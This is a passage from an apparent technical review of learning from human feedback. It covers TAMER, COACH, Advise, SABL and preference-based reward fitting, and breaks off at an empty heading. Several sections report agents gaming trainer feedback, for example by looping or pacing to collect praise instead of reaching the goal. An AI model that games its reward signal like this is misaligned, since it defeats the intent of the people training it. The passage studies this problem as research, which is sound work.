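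Psychologists have tested more directly whether people plan their rewards for a learner that adds them up. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping in the garden. Each person gave feedback on 24 separate moves, which covered every possible step on a nine-tile map. The feedback scale ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers could add up the feedback for any route. One six-step loop, along the path and back through the garden, earned an average total of +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

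Most participants thought that dogs consider future rewards. When asked, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. But they didn't design their feedback to prevent a dog from exploiting it for more rewards. A group of 17 tended to reward any step that kept the dog on the path, even one away from the house, so their dogs could have earned treats by pacing back and forth.

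In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog for eight game days. The dog appeared to improve and then, on the last day, walked the same loop. By then people had cut back their praise, but the average reward for the loop was still +0.67, and it was positive for 24 of them. But the dog's moves followed a preset sequence, so these trainers never saw their rewards cause the looping.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a later study by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, replaced the scripted dog with real learning algorithms. The researchers randomly assigned 180 people to teach one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised the sum of feedback over time, and two treated each signal as evidence about which action the teacher considered correct. People could teach the whole task to the latter two, but not to the four reward maximisers.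 Dogs controlled by the reward maximisers learned to stay on the path and then kept collecting praise there without entering the house.

A simulated teacher showed that the reward maximisers could be taught. It gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path, and it succeeded with all six algorithms in the same number of days. Human teachers did not find this strategy, but they had at most 100 moves to do so, and more practice might have helped. The result is consistent with TAMER's assumption that praise is a comment on the action just taken.

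### Making the goal a way back to the start

If praise causes the loops, one option is to remove it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey of methods that infer feedback from signals such as brain activity, mentions the argument for this but warns that the agent would lose information, since people use praise and criticism in different ways. Knox and Stone reject the option because an agent that receives only punishment has an incentive to end the task as soon as possible. Such an agent will reach the goal only if there is no quicker way to end the task.

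They changed what happens at the goal instead. So far the task has been episodic, meaning that it ends at the goal and the agent counts no reward after that. An agent that has been receiving plenty of praise therefore loses future reward by finishing. In a continuing task, the agent moves from the goal back to the start and keeps collecting reward, so it no longer has this loss. The trainer sees the same maze and robot in both tasks.

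In the corridor, a step right from cell 3 now leads to cell 1. An agent that always steps right earns +1 at every step, so its return is 1 / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this return is 10, while circling between cells 2 and 3 still gives 2.11. Going to the goal is better at every γ below 1.

Uniformly generous feedback also stops mattering in a continuing task. If a trainer adds 0.5 to every signal, the return of every policy rises by 0.5 / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, the same change favours policies that take longer to finish. The remedy still requires trainers to praise progress more than other behaviour. If they reward every step on the path equally, as many of the dog trainers did, pacing back and forth earns as much reward as walking to the house.

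In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world experiment with this one change and 20 to 23 trainers at each γ. Agents did about equally well at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, with the highest rate of full success at 0.99. They did worst at γ = 1, which is unsuitable for a never-ending task because the sums have no limit. The link between praise and failure also disappeared. At the three lowest values of γ, trainers who gave proportionally more praise were more successful.

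### Teaching a goal instead of a route

Success was about the same with γ at 0 and 0.99, but a high γ can also guide the agent in states where it has received no feedback. Suppose the corridor trainer's only feedback is praise for the final step, from cell 3 to the goal. In the continuing version with γ at 0.9, value iteration gives cells 1, 2 and 3 values of about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69, so the agent will walk right from all three. With γ at 0, it would have no preference in cells 1 and 2.

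A high γ makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. If a trainer gives +1 for each step along one route and −1 for everything else, the feedback describes only that route. Knox and Stone therefore ran two tests on the agents that had learned to reach the goal five times within 300 steps.

In the first test, each agent started from 10 different cells that were off the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents found the goal from all 10, and agents trained with lower values of γ succeeded less often. The difference may be partly due to experience, because some agents may have visited those cells more than others during training.

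In the second test, Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route two cells before the goal, so the agent had to find another way, as with the locked door on the way to the kitchen. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal within 100 steps, as did one of 14 at 0.9 and one of 12 at 1. None did at 0 or 0.7. Some trainers had evidently conveyed where the goal was.

### Larger tasks and a pit

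VI-TAMER can update all 30 cells dozens of times between moves, but this would be impossible in a task with millions of states. Most practical algorithms, including Q-learning, update states near the agent's current position more often than others. Knox and Stone call this local bias. To study it, they built a variant of VI-TAMER that plans by simulating 40-step paths from the agent's current position, again with γ at 0.99.

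In the continuing grid world, the 22 agents with full updates took an average of 93 steps to reach the goal for the first time, while the 19 with local bias took 272. Knox and Stone think praise is again responsible. Every cell starts with a value of 0. Because feedback is mostly positive, it raises the values of the cells around the agent, while distant cells stay at 0 until the planner reaches them. The agent therefore stays in the familiar area, where values are higher than on the unexplored route to the goal. The trainer cannot correct this by praising steps near the goal, because the agent is not taking any.

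Giving unexplored states a high initial value would encourage the agent to explore them. But it would also make the agent repeatedly do things the trainer had just criticised, which Knox and Stone expect would frustrate people. They left milder versions of the idea for later work.

With local bias, the continuing version of the grid world was not clearly better than the episodic one. Knox and Stone also tested mountain car, reusing the 19 fixed reward models with another locally biased algorithm. The continuing version was clearly better there. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the top 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version. Performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7.

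Knox and Stone's last experiment added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the goal. In the original episodic grid, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, since the agent could end the punishment only by reaching the goal. With the pit, the agent could end it sooner by falling in. They compared full and local updates in the episodic and continuing versions of the task, with 14 to 16 trainers in each group. Full updates in the continuing task again did best.

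In the episodic task, however, agents with local bias were significantly more likely to reach the goal 10 times than those with full updates. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planners were less likely to find the positive circuits. Similarly, people in Ho and colleagues' study had more success with reward-maximising dogs that learned by trial and error than with those that planned ahead. When the sum of human feedback is the wrong objective, maximising it more effectively can reduce performance on the task.

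Knox and Stone recommend a low γ for practical use because most real tasks are too large to avoid local bias. They suggest high values as a subject for research, preferably in continuing tasks. They also caution that other instructions, or a different way of turning key presses into numbers, might change the results. GUIDE succeeded with γ at 0.99, but its agents also received a coded reward, so its success does not contradict the recommendation.

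## Feedback as a judgement relative to current behaviour

TAMER and the reward-maximising methods use feedback differently, but both assume that a trainer's opinion of an action stays the same while the agent learns. Parents, however, clap when a toddler manages two steps and no longer notice a year later. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people who train agents also judge each action against the learner's recent behaviour. Such feedback is policy-dependent, because the same action in the same state earns a different response once the learner's policy has changed.

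### The same step from three dogs

To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green cells, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider between −50 and +50, labelled with punishments such as a mild electric shock and rewards such as treats.

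A script controlled the dog. It behaved as described for two episodes. In the third, it took the detour in every group, so all the participants judged the same first step of that episode.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, trainers praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it when it was not. A trainer with a fixed opinion of each action would have given the same feedback in all three groups. But the responses varied a lot. The median for the formerly bad dog was +24 but the mean was only +9.8, so some trainers must have punished that dog too.

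### Advantage over the learner's usual choice

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback follows the advantage under the learner's current policy. Suppose a learner has three actions in some state, with action values of 0, 1 and 2, and that its choice there doesn't affect what those values are. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of what the learner usually picks:

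| Learner's habit | Advantage of the worst action | Of the middle action | Of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the worst | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Always picks the middle one | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always picks the best | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A trainer who follows this table gives +1 for the middle action while the learner is poor and −1 for it once the learner is good. This lets the trainer encourage a partly correct attempt without endorsing it permanently. The praise also grows with the size of the improvement, so moving from the worst action to the best receives twice as much praise as moving from the worst to the middle.

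Praise for the best action decreases as the learner chooses it more often. Suppose the best action has value 2 and the worst has value 0. If the learner picks the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, its average is 2p, so the advantage of the best action is 2 − 2p. This advantage is 2 at the start, when p = 0, and falls to 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.2 at p = 0.9. The trainer can therefore stop giving feedback gradually, without signalling that training has ended.

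Feedback like this would also remove the incentive to repeat a loop of actions for reward. In any state, the advantages average to zero over the learner's own choices, so a loop the learner already follows brings no reward on average.

The results of the dog study only partly match the table. For a dog that always takes the detour, the step has an advantage of zero, yet it received the lowest average score. The step should also have scored lower for good dogs than for alright ones, but those two groups did not differ significantly. Participants may have compared the step with the best route as well as with the dog's past behaviour, in which case their feedback mixed the current-policy advantage with the optimal-policy advantage. The experiment does establish that the learner's history can change the sign of the feedback.

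### COACH

COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans") is MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm for this kind of feedback. It adapts a standard design with two parts, in which an actor chooses the actions and a critic estimates state values. After each step, the critic calculates the temporal difference error:

r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

This number tells the actor how much better or worse the step went than expected. If the critic's values are right, it equals the advantage on average. If a trainer's feedback is already an advantage, the agent needs no critic, and COACH uses the feedback f in its place:

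change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, and α is the step size. Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes action a more likely in state s. Praise moves θ in that direction, and criticism moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(s, a) gives more weight to each signal about a rare action, which compensates for the agent taking it less often.

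The convergence argument uses the policy gradient theorem, which describes how a small change in θ affects expected return. If f equals the action value Q^π on average, the update follows the gradient of expected return, and with suitable step sizes the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. Subtracting the same amount from the feedback on every action in a state does not change the expected update. With only two actions, dividing by π in the update cancels the effect of how often the agent takes each one, so the expected update depends only on f(right) − f(left). For the coin-flipping agent in cell 3 of the corridor, the action values under its own policy are −1 and −11, and the advantages are +5 and −5. Both pairs differ by 10, so a trainer could give either pair as feedback.

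This guarantee requires the trainer's feedback to match the advantage in both size and sign, and to adjust to every change in the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that such a trainer would have to see the learner's internal workings. Real trainers can only estimate the policy from the actions they see.

A version for real-time use handles two practical problems. To allow for reaction time, it applies each signal to the decision made d steps earlier. To let one signal affect a longer stretch of behaviour, it keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of the recent ∇π/π terms:

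new trace = λ × old trace + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The agent then changes θ by α × f × trace. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier decisions fade from the trace. At the speed of the study's robot, a decision's share of the credit halves in a little under half a second when λ is 0.95 and in almost four minutes when λ is 0.9999. The trainer could choose between these two values by pressing different buttons.

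### Training a robot and making it forget

The robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn either way, or stay still. One of the paper's co-authors trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that sent +1, −1 or +4, where +4 used the slow-fading trace. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each: following a pink ball, hiding from it, keeping a certain distance from it, going to a cylinder, and alternating between the ball and the cylinder.

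For the cylinder task, the trainer borrowed a technique from animal training. They taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a single +4 for the whole manoeuvre. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but failed at alternating and at the cylinder task. It tended to forget what it had learned earlier, and MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case to show why. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first used a burst of rapid presses to teach it to stay, which the program added up into one large signal, and then taught it to move forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they praised it once for staying, it drove forward.

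Suppose the burst had taught TAMER to predict +5 for staying, and later presses had taught it to predict +3 for moving forward. TAMER would then treat a single press for staying as a rating of +1 and lower its prediction for staying. Once that prediction falls below +3, the robot moves forward. COACH does not treat feedback as a target value, so any praise for staying makes staying more likely. The problem extends well beyond this example if praise fades as agents improve, because TAMER would treat the weaker praise as a lower rating of the action.

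The comparison is less informative about the other failures. MacGlashan and colleagues had expected TAMER to fail with the lure because it cannot credit a long history of behaviour. COACH's long traces could have caused that difference regardless of what the feedback measured. The trainer also knew which style of teaching COACH was meant to support.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee et al., 2019) extends COACH to a neural network whose only input is the Minecraft screen. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, starts with an image encoder trained without human feedback, as Deep TAMER does. It stores short stretches of behaviour that end in a feedback signal and reuses them for many updates. It also keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so that a few signals are enough to change which action is most likely. The agent always takes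 the most likely action because trainers find erratic behaviour hard to judge, although the theory calls for sampling actions according to their probabilities.

Arumugam and colleagues had two members of their team train agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped frequently on patrol, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The original COACH, with a simple linear policy on the same image features, did badly at both tasks. The team left tests with untrained people to future work, so neither COACH study shows how the algorithm performs with an ordinary trainer.

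### COACH with the wrong kind of feedback

A designer cannot be sure that a trainer will report advantages. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) therefore studied trainers who instead report one-step rewards, or give 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy with either kind of feedback because it ignores the discount factor.

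In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so right is better whenever γ is below 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it always goes left. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ and uses a trace that doesn't decay. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum.

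The proof also shows how close COACH can come to treating feedback as a reward. If the trace never fades, COACH credits each action with all the feedback that follows it. True advantages average zero at every later step, so on average they add nothing to that credit. Ordinary praise does not average zero, so a long trace would make the agent seek more of it.

The result for correct-or-incorrect feedback needs a further condition, because its proof assumes that an agent can keep earning one point per correct step forever. In the corridor, the points stop when the agent reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 3 earns 1 point by stepping to the goal, but a discounted total of about 4.7 by stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever.

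Shah and colleagues also compared algorithms in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. E-COACH and the standard Q-learning algorithm did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with one-step rewards, as expected, because it optimizes only for the next signal. It also had difficulty with advantages. It is unclear why Q-learning did well with advantages, since its reward changed every time its policy did. The classical guarantee for potential-based shaping would not explain this result, because it covers only fixed potentials, and Bahrpeyma notes that feedback shifts during training.

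### Feedback as evidence about the right action

"Right" and "wrong" need not measure an amount of anything. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat each label as evidence about which action is optimal. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a label is correct with probability C, the trainer's consistency. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

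C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "right" gives 80% and two give 94%. Equal numbers of each give 50%, as if the trainer had said nothing. When only one action in a state can be optimal, evidence against the others also counts in its favour, and Advise gives each action a weight of

C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

For three actions with Δ values of +2, 0 and −1, the resulting probabilities are about 93%, 6% and 1%. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those it derived from a coded reward and rescales the products to add up to 1, so the human signal never enters the Bellman equation.

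Fading praise does no harm in Advise, because silence leaves Δ unchanged and a late "right" only adds to the evidence. Praise that turns to criticism is more of a problem. If a trainer praises a partly right action three times and criticises it once the learner has improved, Δ is +2, and Advise still assigns a 94% probability to the action being optimal, because it can only treat the trainer's change of mind as noise.

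Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with simulated teachers in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 was the performance of the same learner without advice and 1 was the maximum possible reward. With constant, perfect labels, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three methods that turned labels into numerical rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half the actions and 80% of the labels were correct, Advise was ahead in Frogger but behind in Pac-Man.

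*Policy Shaping* assumes that the designer knows C. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates C separately for each trainer. In a test with eight trainers whose true values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all the estimates converged to the true values. Even a trainer at 0.2 is useful, since the agent can learn to do the opposite of what the feedback recommends. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) lets the adviser's uncertainty vary with each piece of advice and combines the advice with the agent's policy before the agent starts exploring.

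*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) found that people taught better than a simulated teacher. The 26 participants labelled actions in videos of Pac-Man games, and an agent then used Advise to learn from those labels. Over 1,000 games on two boards, agents averaged 462 and 413 points with human labels, 444 and 372 with labels from a program that knew one winning strategy, and 426 and 354 with no labels. The program marked other good strategies as wrong, whereas people accepted them. But all participants judged the same recordings of games the experimenters had played, so the study cannot show whether people's standards shift as a learner improves.

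### What silence means

The participants in that study gave no label 30% of the time. COACH and Advise do not update when a trainer gives no feedback. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that this wastes information. They classified 227 people by how often they responded to correct and incorrect actions. Of these, 125 usually rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, 93 usually responded to both, six mainly punished mistakes, and three rarely responded. When someone in the largest group gives no feedback, the learner has probably made a mistake.

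Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), represents these habits with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems incorrect with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after an incorrect one

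For a trainer who mostly rewards, with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, the probability of silence is 14% after a correct action and 86% after a mistake, so silence is about six times as likely after a mistake. For a trainer who mostly punishes, the figures swap and silence means approval. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct.

Loftin and colleagues tested SABL with people who taught a cartoon dog to chase rats coming from 12 directions. The dog learned the complete task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. This version of SABL assumed that trainers responded to most actions. In a second study, with more dog trainers among the participants, a version called I-SABL estimated each participant's feedback habits during the lesson and succeeded in 50% of sessions,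 compared with 23% for plain SABL.

Each rat was a separate problem, so trainers never had to consider long-term consequences. In a grid world that did involve sequences of moves, SABL failed to find the right policy in most runs when it assumed a trainer who mainly punished but the simulated trainer mainly rewarded.

Policy-dependent trainers would cause similar confusion within a single lesson. Their silence may mean "wrong" early on, but it means "fine" after the learner has mastered a step and the praise has faded. I-SABL can revise its estimate of a trainer's habits, but its model assumes those habits stay the same throughout the lesson.

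### Teaching as communication

The probabilistic methods describe how a learner could interpret feedback. Ho and colleagues ask what people expect a learner to do with it. A boy who gets candy for using the toilet might think "this is a good way to get candy", or he might think "this must be what my parents want". The second is their communication hypothesis. They model a learner that considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

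P(policy | history) ∝ P(policy) × the product of P(feedback | state, action, policy) over all the steps so far

In the simplest version of the communication model, the teacher praises actions that match the target policy and punishes those that don't. A learner that interprets feedback this way has no reason to collect praise by walking in circles. In the experiments with cartoon dogs, people's feedback did create loops with net positive reward, and they failed to teach reward-maximising dogs, which is strong evidence that they were not designing incentives. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in their first experiment by the similarity of their feedback, 17 had rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication model predicts. Only one person's feedback would have suited a reward maximiser. Another 17 rewarded any step on the path, which matches neither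 model.

Their second experiment is also relevant to COACH, because the scripted dog appeared to improve over the week. After each day, the 37 participants rated the dog's current ability and, from the second day on, its improvement since the day before. The ratings followed the script closely, with average correlations of 0.93 for ability and 0.85 for improvement. Policy-dependent feedback requires people to keep track of the learner's policy, and they evidently can in a task this simple. Rewards for correct steps also shrank from the third day on.

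However, the rewards did not shrink to zero. The dog behaved perfectly on days six and seven, when a correct step had no advantage over its usual behaviour, and people still rewarded it. On the last day, the dog walked the loop. No step can improve on perfect behaviour, so a trainer who reported advantages would have given the loop a negative total, but the participants gave it a positive one.

The simple communication model has the opposite difficulty with MacGlashan and colleagues' dogs. A teacher who only signalled correctness would have punished the detour every time, because it was never the correct route, yet people rewarded it when the dog had previously behaved badly. Ho and colleagues suggest extending their model to teachers who consider what the learner already knows. Such a teacher might praise the detour to signal improvement, and it would then be hard to distinguish communication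 from advantage from the feedback alone.

Later work on punishment supports the idea that people want their signals to carry a message. In four experiments, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that people expected a harmless punishment that communicated something to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations preferred it. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the recipient could infer the intention behind the punishment. But Loftin and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Knox and others in which people gave similar feedback whether they thought the agent could learn or believed they were rating a fixed performance. If feedback were mainly a way to communicate with a learner, one would expect it to change when people believed the agent could not learn.

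### Fading feedback and tired trainers

Several studies have found that people give less feedback as training goes on. The advantage predicts this decline, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may also get tired. Ho and colleagues' second experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because the dog improved as participants spent more time on the task, and there was no comparison group whose dog did not improve.

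Fatigue doesn't explain the first dog study, in which everyone had watched a dog for two episodes, yet the groups still differed in whether they praised or criticised the same step. It also fits poorly with the Minecraft results. Feedback to Deep COACH declined as the agent learned to patrol, rose again when the agent forgot part of the route, and almost stopped once it had recovered. A tired trainer would be unlikely to resume like this, although these trainers were two of the paper's authors and knew the theory. In the 2012 experiment that Loftin and colleagues cite, feedback also declined over time and could resume when the learner made mistakes.

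A renewed increase in feedback after the agent makes mistakes is still weak evidence that feedback is policy-dependent. A trainer who always punishes errors and never comments on correct steps judges each action the same way whatever the agent's current policy, but will also give feedback more often when the agent makes more errors. To rule this out, an experiment has to compare the feedback that learners with different histories receive for the same action, as the first dog study did for a single step.

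## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

A trainer who praises and scolds an agent while it learns has to judge each action against a standard that may shift as the agent improves. An annotator who picks the better of two recordings judges them against each other, and doesn't need to be present while the agent acts. This matters for deep reinforcement learning, where an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people about less than 1% of what their agents did. They fitted a reward function to the answers, and the agents practised on that function the rest of the time.

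They chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores. Ji and Chen similarly observed that people gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour. But a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information and, as *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) notes, does not directly show which step led to the preference.

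Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons for less than 10 times the human effort.

### The procedure

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
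2. A program cuts short segments out of the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to an annotator in pairs. The annotator picks one, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward function r̂, a neural network, to all the answers collected so far.

The program discards pairs that the annotator can't compare. The annotator makes comparisons most often at the start, before the agent has learned anything about the task, and less often later. But the comparisons have to continue throughout training, because agents trained on a reward function fitted only to early clips learned strange behaviour.

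### From choices to rewards

Fitting r̂ requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons. For two segments A and B, let R(A) and R(B) be the sums of r̂ over their steps. The model gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

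The 

probability that a person prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The sums are partial returns without discounting. Whether people actually compare clips by summed reward is disputed.

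Training makes the observed answers as probable as possible by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) ln P(B preferred to A)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the annotator chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are ½.

Suppose a walking robot can do only three things in a step, stride, stand or fall, and r̂ is simply one number for each. Clip A shows a stride and then standing, while clip B shows standing and then a fall. The annotator prefers A. Gradient descent changes each number by

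step size × (1 − P(A preferred to B)) × (occurrences in A − occurrences in B)

With a step size of 1 and all three numbers starting at 0, two updates on this one answer give:

| | Stride | Stand | Fall | P(A preferred to B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| After one update | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 73% | 0.31 |
| After two updates | 0.77 | 0 | −0.77 | 82% | 0.19 |

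The updates get smaller as the prediction approaches the annotator's answer. The reward for standing stays at 0 because standing occurs in both clips. If clip A had shown a stride and a jump, the rewards for both would have risen by the same amount, and only further comparisons could show whether the annotator liked the stride, the jump or both.

One of two adjustments Christiano and colleagues made was to assume a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious, but the logistic formula gives such slips almost no probability when the sums are far apart. If R(A) exceeds R(B) by 10 and the annotator picks B, that one answer adds 10 to the loss and can distort the fit. With the 10% assumption, the predicted probability of B never falls below 5%, so the same slip adds only about 3 to the loss.

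The other adjustment sets the zero point, which comparisons cannot determine because adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount. The researchers shifted and rescaled r̂ to have a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing it to the policy. They also fitted three networks to different random samples of the answers and averaged their normalised outputs.

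In the standard robot tasks, the agent could also learn about the goal without a reward, because an episode ended when the robot fell over. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, so all episodes had the same length. Equal lengths also prevent the reward function's arbitrary zero point from giving the agent a reason to delay finishing, as generous praise did in Knox and Stone's episodic tasks.

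### Simulated robots and Atari games

The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a coded reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then took three to five seconds per comparison. For reference, the researchers also trained agents on answers from a simulated annotator, a program that always picks the clip with the higher coded reward.

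With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the coded reward, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, people's answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot that did significantly better with human answers, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Several of these robots have bodies quite unlike ours, which is one case where Zhang and colleagues consider learning from preferences attractive.

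With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the coded reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted function gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. If so, r̂ served partly as a value function, even though in the model it is a plain reward.

The Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, which often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the game's score. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, agents improved a lot but did not match it. With human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the game's score. The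 game gives points for overtaking, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance, but annotators also favoured clips in which the agent was getting closer to the cars ahead.

These results showed in 2017 that comparisons could train deep networks at a reasonable price. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. The evidence from human feedback is thin, however, because each result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The researchers also supplied the 900 comparisons that taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no coded reward existed.

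Another of their experiments tested whether comparisons help for reasons besides human consistency. They fitted r̂ directly to each clip's exact total reward, as if annotators could give perfect scores. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than fitting r̂ to comparisons, probably because the totals varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

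### Stale rewards in the Bellman update

After fitting, r̂ takes the place of the coded reward in the value update. An algorithm that learns action values moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the next state. A coded reward never changes, but r̂ changes with every refit. Suppose the agent once took a step for which r̂ was 0.5, and that the value of the next state is 2. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3. If later comparisons lower r̂ for that step to −0.2, the target should be 1.6. The value of the next state is also out of date, because it is a sum of rewards predicted by older versions of r̂.

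TAMER doesn't have this problem because it stores no sums of future rewards, and VI-TAMER could recompute every value between moves because its grid was small. Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient algorithms that learn from fresh experience and then discard it. These algorithms handle a changing reward better but need far more experience.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead reuses old experience. Its agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores past steps in a large replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. Each step is stored with the reward that r̂ assigned at the time, so after a few refits the buffer contains rewards from different versions of r̂. PEBBLE therefore relabels the whole buffer after every refit, replacing each old reward with the one the new r̂ assigns. In the example, the stored 0.5 becomes −0.2. Relabelling requires no further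 human answers. The learned values still lag behind for a while, but every update now moves them towards the latest reward function. In a test with a four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance significantly.

### PEBBLE's unsupervised start

An untrained robot twitches at random, so early clips look much alike and an annotator has little basis for choosing between them. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before asking anything. During this phase, the reward depends on how unusual the agent's current state is:

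exploration reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The neighbours are other states in the replay buffer, and k is a fixed whole number. An agent that maximises this reward keeps moving into states it has rarely visited, so the annotator's first questions show a wider range of behaviour. Relabelling also makes the exploration data useful later, since r̂ can assign rewards to it.

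With 1,400 answers from a simulated annotator, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the coded reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented the 2017 method with a newer policy gradient algorithm, but with the same number of answers it fell short of that algorithm trained on the coded reward. They taught the one-legged robot to do a backflip by answering 50 comparisons themselves, whereas the 2017 work used 900. A two-legged robot could earn the maximum coded reward while walking on only one leg, but it walked on both after training with 200 human comparisons.

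### Choosing which clips to compare

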